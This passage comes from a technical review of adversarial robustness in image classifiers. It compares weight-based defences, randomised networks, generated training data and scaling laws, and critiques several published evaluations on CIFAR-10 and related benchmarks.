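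S2O's gain on ResNet-18 looks smaller against baselines from other groups. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 47.95% for PGD training and 48.96% for TRADES. Jin and colleagues' networks with S2O score only 0.4 and 0.5 points higher, which is less than half of the gain over their own baseline for PGD and a little over half for TRADES. These comparisons are rough because the groups used different code and perhaps different settings. But differences between laboratories are about as large as S2O's effect, so only a rerun with and without S2O under the same conditions could measure it well.

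Such a rerun would take little compute. The code is public, and at the reported speed a ResNet-18 with S2O trains in about 20 hours on a GTX 1080 Ti, an old consumer graphics card. Five runs with the penalty and five without would take about eight days on one such card, plus the time to test each model with AutoAttack at an epoch chosen on held-out images.

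## Weight decay, norm limits and random weights

S2O's average gain of about one point under AutoAttack should be compared with the gains from simpler controls on the weights. Weight decay limits the size of the weights, Absum limits the sum of each filter's entries, and a spectral-norm limit restricts how much a layer can stretch its input. Other methods add random noise to the weights or features.

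The same weights can satisfy one of these limits and violate another. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image and at each position adds up the products of weights and inputs. The table compares three two-by-two filters. The largest stretch is the greatest factor by which a filter can multiply the Euclidean length of its input, assuming the image wraps around at the edges.

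| Filter (top row; bottom row) | Sum of squares | Size of the sum | Largest stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1; 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, −1; 1, −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1; 1, −1 | 4 | 2 | 2.83 |

Weight decay penalises all three filters equally. Absum does not penalise the second filter, although that filter amplifies alternating light and dark columns as strongly as the first amplifies uniform brightness. A spectral-norm limit of 3 would allow only the third filter.

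### Weight decay

Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. With a learning rate η, a step of plain gradient descent becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η∇L.

When η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step shrinks every weight by 0.005% before the gradient of the loss moves it.

For a linear classifier, weight decay directly limits the damage from an ℓ2 attack. It limits ℓ∞ damage only loosely, because ‖w‖₁ can be up to 55 times ‖w‖₂ on a CIFAR image. According to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018), early researchers generally dismissed weight decay as a defence because they didn't regard adversarial examples as an overfitting problem.

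Adversarial training turned out to be very sensitive to λ. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, listed the settings of 21 earlier methods and found three values of λ in use: 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005. They then ran PGD training on a wide network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, changing only λ:

| λ | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
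| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Raising the weight decay λ from 0.0002 to 0.0005 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 3.5 points, more than three times S2O's average gain, and hardly changed clean accuracy. A researcher who tuned λ on clean images would therefore have no reason to choose 0.0005.

The choice of λ can also reverse a comparison between methods. TRADES originally used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training. With those values, Pang and colleagues' PGD-trained network beats their TRADES network by 1.3 points under AutoAttack, but TRADES leads by 1.6 points when both use 0.0005. PGD training had therefore seemed to catch up with TRADES partly because of the difference in λ and partly because of early stopping.

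Rice and colleagues tested weight decay as a remedy for robust overfitting and found little benefit, but the weakest value they tried was 0.0005. So they could see the harm from stronger weight decay, but not how much their baseline already benefited compared with the weaker values used in other papers.

Part of the effect comes from overfitting, which began earlier when λ was small. But when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began, a λ of 0.0005 still gave the best robustness. Smaller weights are also only part of the explanation, because many of these networks use batch normalisation, which cancels a change in the overall scale of the preceding layer's weights. Weight decay can still matter in such a layer because a gradient step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones.

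More weight decay is not always better. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), PGD-20 accuracy for another architecture peaked at 54.1% with λ = 0.0005 and fell to 49.7% at both 0.0004 and 0.0007. In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022) reset λ at every step according to the strength of the updates from the classification loss and from the weight penalty. They report relative robustness gains of 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100 over the best fixed value. A relative gain of 10% would raise a robust accuracy of 50% to 55%.

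### Absum

In *Absum*, Kanai, Ida and colleagues (2019) tried to defend networks against the single Fourier attack, which adds a wave pattern of one frequency to an image. The attacker needs to know only that the target is a convolutional network, because convolutions respond predictably to such waves.

A penalty on absolute weights limits this response, but Kanai and colleagues found that a penalty strong enough to help also kept the network from fitting its training images. They argued that it guards against inputs that cannot occur. The worst input for a filter is positive where the weights are positive and negative where they are negative, but the ReLU units before most convolutions never output negative numbers. They therefore considered an input of all ones and penalised the filter's response to it:

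λ·|k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ|,

summed over all the filters. A filter can keep large weights at no cost if they cancel. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, and requiring them to add up to zero still leaves eight free to vary. Reducing the sum of absolute or squared weights to zero would leave none.

The argument has a gap, because the attacker's change to a filter's inputs can be negative even if the inputs never are. If an activation falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the filter receives a change of −0.3. The change can therefore have the worst pattern of signs, and a filter whose weights add up to zero may still amplify it strongly. Absum limits how strongly a filter responds to uniform changes and leaves other patterns to the rest of training.

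Absum worked well against the single Fourier attack. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network kept 53.9% accuracy with Absum and 11.4% with weight decay when the attack used the most damaging frequency at a strength of 10/255. Clean accuracy was lower with Absum, at 89.7% instead of 94.7%.

Absum alone did not help against PGD, so Kanai and colleagues combined it with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under PGD, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 elsewhere:

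| Addition to PGD training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.86% | 48.77% | 26.24% | – |
| Weight decay | 85.96% | 49.38% | 27.05% | 50.40% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 87.06% | 49.45% | 26.14% | 51.49% |
| Absum | 90.78% | 49.39% | 27.25% | 52.74% |
| Spectral-norm limit | 76.92% | 48.74% | 26.61% | 50.80% |

On CIFAR-10, Absum and weight decay differ by 0.01 points. Absum's advantage is clearer on the two digit datasets, MNIST and SVHN. The comparison may understate the benefit of weight decay, because Kanai and colleagues tried only powers of ten for its strength and could have missed a narrow peak like the one near 0.0005. AutoAttack did not exist at the time, so those gains on MNIST and SVHN still need to be tested with it.

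### Limiting how far a layer can stretch

ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so in a plain ReLU network the layers' spectral norms, which limit how far each layer can stretch a change, multiply:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖Wₙ‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂.

A Lipschitz constant of the network is any number that can replace this product in the inequality. A small one gives a certificate of robustness. If the constant is K, an ℓ2 change of length d can alter the difference between two logits by at most √2·K·d, so no change shorter than 1.41/K can alter the predicted class of an image with a margin of 2.

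A spectral-norm limit reduces any stretch above a chosen threshold to that threshold. If a layer stretches one direction by 2 and another by 0.5, a limit of 1 reduces the first factor to 1 and leaves the second at 0.5. An orthogonality penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖_F² pushes both factors towards 1. This stops the layer from amplifying an attack or shrinking useful differences between images, which could otherwise fade over many layers.

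The product is usually far larger than the network's real sensitivity, because it would be accurate only if the direction each layer stretches most were also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their true stretch is 1. If each of 18 layers overstated the stretch by a factor of 1.5, the product would be almost 1,500 times too large. The bound also doesn't account for ReLU units that are switched off near a particular image and therefore pass on no change.

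Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, loosen the bound further. A block whose inner layers have a constant of 1 has a bound of 2, so the eight blocks of an 18-layer residual network together have a bound of 2⁸ = 256. With a margin of 2, the guaranteed safe distance is 0.0055, about a hundredth of the usual ℓ2 budget. Orthogonal layers remove the mismatch between successive linear layers, but not the looseness from skip connections and inactive units.

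A tight limit also restricts what the network can learn, because the network must respond strongly to a small change to classify two similar images differently by a wide margin. When Kanai and colleagues used ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a limit of 0.5 per convolution raised accuracy under the worst single-frequency attack to 74.0%, well above Absum's, but clean accuracy was only 88.4%. Absum ran about ten times faster.

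Adding the same limit to PGD training on CIFAR-10 brought no gain. The best threshold was 10, the loosest of the five tested, which may have barely constrained the network. Batch normalisation after each convolution could also restore some of the scale that the limit removed. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a strict limit on the whole network would do.

### Adv-BNN: a distribution for every weight

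Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights. Each weight has its own mean μ and standard deviation s. Every forward pass draws

w = μ + s·z,

where z is fresh standard Gaussian noise, independent for every weight. A KL penalty keeps the distribution close to a simple Gaussian prior. To classify an image, the network averages its probabilities over 10 to 20 draws. This differs from a PAC-Bayes analysis, where the noise can exist only in the proof.

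Random weights did not improve robustness on their own, but they appeared to improve it a lot when combined with adversarial training. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.035, accuracy under PGD rose from 31.1% to 45.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.4% to 37.6% on STL-10, a ten-class set of larger photographs.

The attack drew one new set of weights per step. Liu and colleagues expected the noise to cancel over many steps, and accuracy barely changed when they ran 1,000 steps. But PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient. Suppose the gradient for one colour value has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. A single draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time, and an average over 50 draws gives it 76% of the time. Adding steps doesn't make any single step more reliable, so a stable result after 1,000 noisy steps doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst perturbation.

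Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, repeated the STL-10 test with gradients averaged over several draws at every step. He also retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network used as the baseline:

| Network | Clean | Budget 0.035 | Budget 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one draw per attack step | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
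| Adv-BNN also trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The test in the last row also uses averaged gradients. Adv-BNN's original advantage at the smaller budget was 10.2 points. The better attack removed 7.3 of those points and the retuned baseline another 3.2, leaving Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. Its clean accuracy was still six points higher than the retuned baseline's, so random weights may have improved the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness even though they didn't raise robustness.

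Training with the stronger attack gave Adv-BNN a small lead, which Zimmermann thought might come from the choice of settings. He did not retest CIFAR-10 because of problems in the published code, so the 14-point gain there has not been checked in a comparable way. That figure is probably too high as well, since the original test used the same one-draw attack.

### Weight-covariance alignment

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020) keeps the weights fixed after training and adds Gaussian noise to the features entering the last layer. The noise has a learned covariance matrix Σ, so different features can receive correlated noise.

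For two classes, they prove that an attack raises the probability of a wrong answer by at most

Δ / √(2π·wᵀΣw),

where w is the last layer's weight vector and Δ is the most that the attack can shift the score without noise. Take two features with weights of 1 and noise of variance 1. If the noise is independent, wᵀΣw is 2, and with Δ = 0.5 the limit is 14 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.8, wᵀΣw rises to 3.6 and the limit falls to 10.5. Correlated noise therefore tightens this bound when it lines up with the weights, whereas correlation could only loosen the bound behind S2O.

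The training loss, which needs no adversarial images, rewards a large value of ln(wᵀΣw) for each class. Weight decay on the last layer and Σ stops both from growing without limit.

The theorem limits the gap between clean and attacked accuracy, but a small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy under attack. Enough noise would close the gap by making the classifier guess on every image. Noise also can't replace a sufficient margin, because if an attack pushes the noise-free score across the boundary between two classes, symmetric noise leaves the answer wrong more than half the time.

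On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 71.4% under a ten-step PGD attack (ε = 8/255) that averaged gradients over 50 draws. With one draw per step, accuracy under attack was 75.1%, so averaging lowered it by only 3.7 points. But the attack's step size was ε/10, so ten steps could move a colour value by at most ε, half the width of the permitted range. In a second test with 100 random restarts, accuracy was 71.2%.

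Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did much better:

| ℓ∞ budget | PGD with 100 restarts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.2% | 51.7% |
| 8/255 | 71.2% | 49.0% |
| 16/255 | 69.7% | 48.8% |
| 32/255 | 56.4% | 44.3% |

A query attack that beats a white-box attack by 22 points is a standard warning sign. Eustratiadis and colleagues checked for this sign and reported that their method passed, but they compared PGD only with attacks that change a few pixels.

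Chance may explain part of Square Attack's success. Every query draws new noise, so a long search can stop on an image that the network misclassified only once, unless the tester checks it again with fresh noise. That would fit the small difference in results between budgets of 1/255 and 16/255. But PGD also gained very little from a budget 16 times larger, which suggests it was searching the allowed perturbations poorly. The 71.4% can't be ranked against the accuracy of PGD-trained networks without a test that combines better step sizes, averaging and repeated checks.

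### ATWR and the drop that fell to zero

Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, add weight decay to a loss on both clean and adversarial images:

clean loss + adversarial loss + 0.005·‖W‖².

They call the method adversarial training with weight regularisation (ATWR). They report that on CIFAR-10, PGD lowered the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, by 65.93 percentage points without a defence and by 0.00 points with ATWR.

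Pham and colleagues state a budget of ε = 0.1. They don't name the norm used in the tests, but their attacks step along gradient signs, which suggests ℓ∞. With colour values between 0 and 1, this budget is 25.5/255, more than three times the usual one.

They describe every attack as white-box, and in their pseudocode they generate the training images against the current network. They never state whether they recomputed the test images against each defended network or reused images made for the undefended one. The other attacks give some evidence about which they did. BIM is essentially PGD without the random start, and C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small change that flips the label. EATR, a sister method, trains on images from all four attacks.

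| MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 | No defence | ATWR | EATR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.19% | 85.62% | 82.19% |
| FGSM | 48.13% | 15.62% | 33.75% |
| PGD | 26.26% | 85.62% | 82.19% |
| BIM | 40.94% | 3.44% | 16.88% |
| C&W | 84.58% | 22.50% | 62.81% |

FGSM, BIM and C&W all damaged the ATWR network more than the undefended one. Reused images would be unlikely to do that, so Pham and colleagues probably recomputed at least these three attacks.

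The PGD attack on the ATWR network failed. It left 85.62% accuracy, although every image that FGSM produces in its one step within the same budget is also available to PGD. FGSM left 15.62%, so the network's true robust accuracy on these images is at most 15.62%. PGD was already weak on the undefended network, where it left 26.26% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained networks scored below 4% under PGD at less than a third of this budget.

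One possible cause is the single step in Pham and colleagues' formula for PGD training images. They set its size, α, to 2/255. If the tests used the same formula, PGD covered less than a tenth of the permitted distance. The 0.00 shows only that this version of PGD didn't lower the network's accuracy. The sample also seems small, since the accuracies for ATWR are all multiples of 1/320, apart from rounding.

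The drop in accuracy under attack is a misleading measure of robustness, because a network that gives every image the same label has a drop of zero. The third method, ATGR, penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. On CIFAR-10, five of the six networks trained with it scored 9.38% both with and without an attack, which is about the level of guessing. Pham and colleagues suggest using ATGR to detect attacks but report no detection results.

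The summary tables also conflict with the detailed results. For ResNet50 with ATWR on CIFAR-10, accuracy under C&W is 91.50% in one table and 0.00% in another. The experiments also don't include the same mixed loss without the weight penalty, so they could not have isolated the contribution of weight decay even if the attack had worked.

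## More data, larger networks and the ceiling within one threat model

Methods that act on a network's weights have mostly gained one to three points under AutoAttack. Extra training images combined with longer training have gained more than thirteen points on a single architecture. These gains shrink as the data and the networks grow, and the limit for CIFAR-10 is about 90% by one forecast.

### Unlabelled images

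CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reasoned that robustness mostly requires a network's answer to stay the same around an image, and that a network can learn this without knowing the correct label. They proposed robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
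3. Train a second network on both sets with TRADES.

The first network only has to be accurate on clean images. Carmon and colleagues used a classifier to pick 500,000 suitable pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. At ε = 8/255, the second network kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. Its clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% against 84.9%. In later AutoAttack tests, the two methods scored 59.5% and 53.1%, so most of the lead remained. When Carmon and colleagues replaced step 3 with ordinary training on the same images, clean accuracy reached 96.4% but robust accuracy was 0%.

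One experiment tested how much extra SVHN images help without their labels. Self-training on 531,000 of them with the labels removed still gained 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

Both the number and the choice of extra images affect robust accuracy. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, and a newly selected set of 500,000 gained 0.71 points over Carmon and colleagues' set. Adding more images from the same collection eventually stops helping, because fewer and fewer of them show anything from CIFAR-10's ten classes.

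### Generated images

A diffusion model can supply relevant images without anyone collecting more real ones. It creates a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers on pictures from an early diffusion model, DDPM. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, switched to a newer one, EDM. This lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, from 3.17 to 1.97, although people can't tell the two models' pictures apart.

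Wang and colleagues used a version of EDM trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. It generates images of a requested class, so every image comes with a label. For their set of one million, they generated five million images and kept the 20% of each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Each epoch still contained 50,000 images, most of them generated.

The table compares networks with one architecture, WideResNet-70-16, at ε = 8/255:

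| Generated images | Diffusion model | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | DDPM | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | DDPM | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 1 million | EDM | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| 5 million | EDM | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| 50 million | EDM | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

A million EDM images did almost as well as a hundred million DDPM images, with a fifth of the epochs. Within the EDM rows, the number of images and the length of training rise together, so the table can't separate their effects, though results for a smaller network help a little. With one million images, doubling both the epochs and the batch size added 0.6 points, while using 50 million images and four times the epochs added 3.8. Most of that larger gain probably came from the images, but the comparison doesn't include a run of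 1,600 epochs on the smaller set. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, since five repeated runs had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

Wang and colleagues also report that EDM images eliminated robust overfitting, which supports the view that a shortage of data causes it. It is less clear why the images help, because the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 pictures as the classifier and so can't supply new facts about cats or lorries. It presumably contributes its built-in assumptions about how pictures vary, which the classifier learns from the generated images.

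### A fitted law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this approach can go. They trained eight wide networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, and almost every network saw each image only once. After more than 230 runs, they fitted the formula

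L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where L is the TRADES loss on attacked test images, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E′ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. The fitted constants are A = 6.69, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23, and the other two depend on image quality:

E′ = 0.48·(1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = 9.89·(1 + FID)^−0.28.

A linear fit to the same runs gives accuracy as a function of the loss L: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. This accuracy is measured under a 40-step PGD attack with a logit-based loss, and tends to be about one percentage point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

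Training takes roughly 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, about nine times as many as ordinary training would.

These formulas give the following forecasts for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best generator in the study had an FID of 1.65, and an FID of 0 represents an unlimited supply of perfect CIFAR-10 images.

| Parameters and images (each) | Training operations | Accuracy, FID 1.65 | Accuracy, FID 0 |
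|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| 10⁹ | 7.8 × 10²¹ | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| 10¹⁰ | 7.8 × 10²³ | 78.9% | 84.1% |
| 10¹¹ | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 80.9% | 86.4% |
| 10¹³ | 7.8 × 10²⁹ | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Unlimited | – | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Each of the first three steps down the table takes a hundred times more computation and yields a smaller gain than the one before. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, which would keep 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024 running for about 3,000 years.

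The law was more useful for dividing a realistic amount of computation between network size and training images. It implies that parameters and images should increase at about the same rate, and that Wang and colleagues' network was too large for the computation they used. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million. Trained on more images with the same total computation, it reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than Wang and colleagues' network. Their best network used more computation and 500 million training images, and reached 73.71% with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

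The relative benefit of more data and larger networks may differ for other attacks and datasets. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested networks with black-box attacks and found that using ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by about 3.2% on average, while making the network ten times larger lowered it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on much larger collections.

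### How firm the ceiling is

The largest training runs in the study used on the order of 10²¹ operations, so the forecast for 10³⁰ lies a billion times beyond the evidence. The formula also has a built-in ceiling, because it contains the constant E′. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a simpler power law, without such a constant, to the runs on one generator's images, and it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. Under the formula with the constant, the loss on those images can never fall below 0.56. Only much larger training runs could show which forecast is right.

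The ceiling also depends on the formula. A third version, which treats image quality differently, has a minimum loss of 0.52 for perfect images. The same straight line converts that to a ceiling of 86.8%, three points below the main forecast. The line may also bend at losses lower than any network has reached.

These weaknesses make the figure of 90% uncertain, but Bartoldson and colleagues had a separate reason to expect a limit well below 100%.

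### People on the attacked images

Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong without any attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of these images. The three people then classified the originals.

The people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly on average, and GPT-4 classified 44% correctly. If the people would have classified all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test set would be 90.46%, very close to the forecast ceiling.

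Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer showed their original class. Some were too blurred or confusing to recognise. In 39% of the 727, the attack had turned the image into a picture of something else, and most people gave it the same wrong label as the network. A robust network that labels such a picture "deer" may be giving a sensible answer, although the benchmark label is still "horse". Leaving out all 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

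This undermines the assumption that a change of 8/255 never alters what a CIFAR picture shows. But the human figure of 90.46% doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed for them, because the attacker aimed at the network. The people also got more than a tenth of the unaltered originals wrong, so roughly three points of their nine-point error came from pictures that were hard to begin with. Three colleagues who know the project are a small and unusual sample. The experiment is good evidence that the benchmark contains invalid images, but the close match between the two estimates of 90% may be a coincidence.

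A newer study found a much larger gap between networks and human perception. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied all possible images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a class with over 90% probability. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident enough. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the samples spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, compared with only 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class.

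A set that extends in almost every direction is likely to pass close to any photograph, which would explain why a small change to the photograph is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the best network's set had far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

The sampling method may account for part of that relationship. It starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. A tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, so the samples stay almost as spread out as the initial noise. The estimated dimension therefore partly measures how easy the network is to fool. The two studies also concern different images, so a network could agree with people on every image within 8/255 of a photograph and still confidently label random noise as a cat.

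### The best scores so far

The table lists recent leading results under ℓ∞ attacks, with an average for ImageNet:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.28% (AutoAttack) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% (AutoAttack) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% (best known attack) |
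| ImageNet, 4/255 | Average of 30 robust networks | 73.12% | 46.69% (AutoAttack) |

*VanillaBench* (July 2026) gives the figures for MeanSparse and ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a stronger attack erased the apparent gain from MeanSparse, so 73.71% is the safer figure for CIFAR-10. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues' 2023 network still had the highest robust accuracy under the best known attacks on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, came within a point, with 41.80% robust accuracy and 83.08% clean accuracy.

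Changes to how the weights are trained look small beside these results. Generated images and longer training raised the accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 by 13.6 points under AutoAttack. AWP added at most 3.1 points in Wu and colleagues' main comparison, S2O added about one point on average, and correcting the weight decay added 3.5. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists the AWP network at 28.86%, almost 14 points below the top entry.

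The comparison is less one-sided when it includes computation. According to the fitted law, doubling the computation for a network with 10⁸ parameters and 10⁸ images would gain about 1.1 points with the best generator. S2O's gain of one point for about a fifth more training time would be more efficient if it held for such networks, but fine-tuning with S2O raised the accuracy of networks trained on synthetic images by at most 0.4 points. Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Wang and colleagues and Bartoldson and colleagues both average the weights and set the weight decay to 0.0005.

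Robustness still lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* compares each robust network with an ordinarily trained network of the same or similar architecture and finds an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches are approximate. With exact matches alone, the loss on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points. Theorists disagree about whether such a loss is unavoidable.

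### The Gaussian model: robustness needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied a model in which robustness is possible but takes more data to learn. In Carmon and colleagues' restatement, the label y is +1 or −1, and an image with d inputs is x = yμ + noise. The vector μ has squared length d, and the noise is independent Gaussian with variance σ² = √(d·n₀), where n₀ is the number of labelled images that ordinary learning needs. The learner averages y·x over its n training images and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier.

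Suppose every entry of μ is 1 or −1. Each weight then equals that entry plus an error of typical size σ/√n. These errors partly cancel when the classifier adds up its score for a clean image. But an ℓ∞ attacker can shift the score by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up the weights' absolute values, so nothing in that sum cancels.

Take n₀ = 100, d = 10⁸ and ε = 0.25:

- With 100 training images, the typical error in a weight is about 32, far larger than the correct value of 1 or −1. The classifier still gets 84% of clean images right. But the attack shifts the score by about 6.3 times its average size, so almost every image fails.
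- With 25,000 training images, the typical error is 2. The attack shifts the score by less than half its average size, and the classifier is almost always right even under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can succeed with fewer than n₀·ε²√(d/n₀)/(8 ln d) images. In this example the limit is only 42 images, fewer than ordinary learning needs, so the bound is informative only when d is even larger.

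Carmon and colleagues showed that the additional images don't need labels. In the example, their theorem guarantees success with 100 labelled images and 1.8 million unlabelled ones. If only a fraction of the unlabelled images are relevant, the learner needs a larger number of relevant images than if all of them were, which fits the experience with 80 Million Tiny Images.

The model requires √(d/n₀) to be much larger than 1/ε². For ε = 0.25 and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR image, n₀ would have to be far below 12, yet an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier needs thousands of images. The model also doesn't explain why generated images help. A generator that learned μ by averaging the same examples would reproduce the same errors, however many images it generated. In the model, enough data makes the classifier almost perfect on both clean and attacked images, so the model predicts neither a lasting loss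 of clean accuracy nor a ceiling.

### A conflict that more data cannot remove

Tsipras and colleagues (2019) constructed a data distribution for which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label with probability p. Many weak features each equal the label times a small number η, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1.

With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right 99.9% of the time. But an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature to 0.03 in the wrong direction, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94. With p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right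 95% of the time with or without the attack.

No classifier can be highly accurate on both clean and attacked images. A classifier with clean error δ has an accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) under this attack. With p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, that limit is 19%. The attack makes the weak features look as they would for the other label, so an attacked image is indistinguishable from a clean image of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier that labels those clean images correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked ones.

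The result holds only if the attacker can disguise one class as the other. Yang and colleagues (2020) replied that real image classes are too far apart for this. In the standard datasets they measured, images with different labels lay more than twice the usual budget apart, so the permitted neighbourhoods of two such images can't overlap. A rule that labels each point by the nearest class could therefore be both accurate and robust. They concluded that the loss of clean accuracy comes from training methods, not from the images.

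The separation means such a rule exists for the images in a dataset, but training may not find it, and it may fail on new photographs. If an attacker can change a picture of a horse by no more than 8/255 and make people call it a deer, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' deceptive images, then horses and deer may lie closer together than the distances between unaltered photographs suggest.

The results with generated images fit Yang and colleagues' account better than Tsipras and colleagues' account of a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. On WideResNet-70-16, clean accuracy rose by 8 points and robust accuracy by 13.6, so much of the apparent conflict was avoidable. A smaller conflict could still appear once networks approach the best achievable combination of the two.

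### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021) offered a reason why robustness may need large networks. Under certain assumptions, if a network fits n training examples with noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, its steepest slope must be at least of the order of √(nd/p), where d is the number of input values per example and p now stands for the number of parameters. About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but keeping the slope gentle, which limits the damage from an attack, requires about nd.

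For CIFAR-10's original training set, nd is about 154 million, which is within the range of network sizes that Bartoldson and colleagues tested. Adding 50 million generated images raises nd to about 1.5 × 10¹¹, more than 500 times the number of parameters in Wang and colleagues' network. Yet that network was far more robust than one trained without the extra images. The law covers only networks that fit the noise in their labels, so this result doesn't refute it. Training used each generated image fewer than two times on average, so Wang and colleagues' network had little chance to memorise it.

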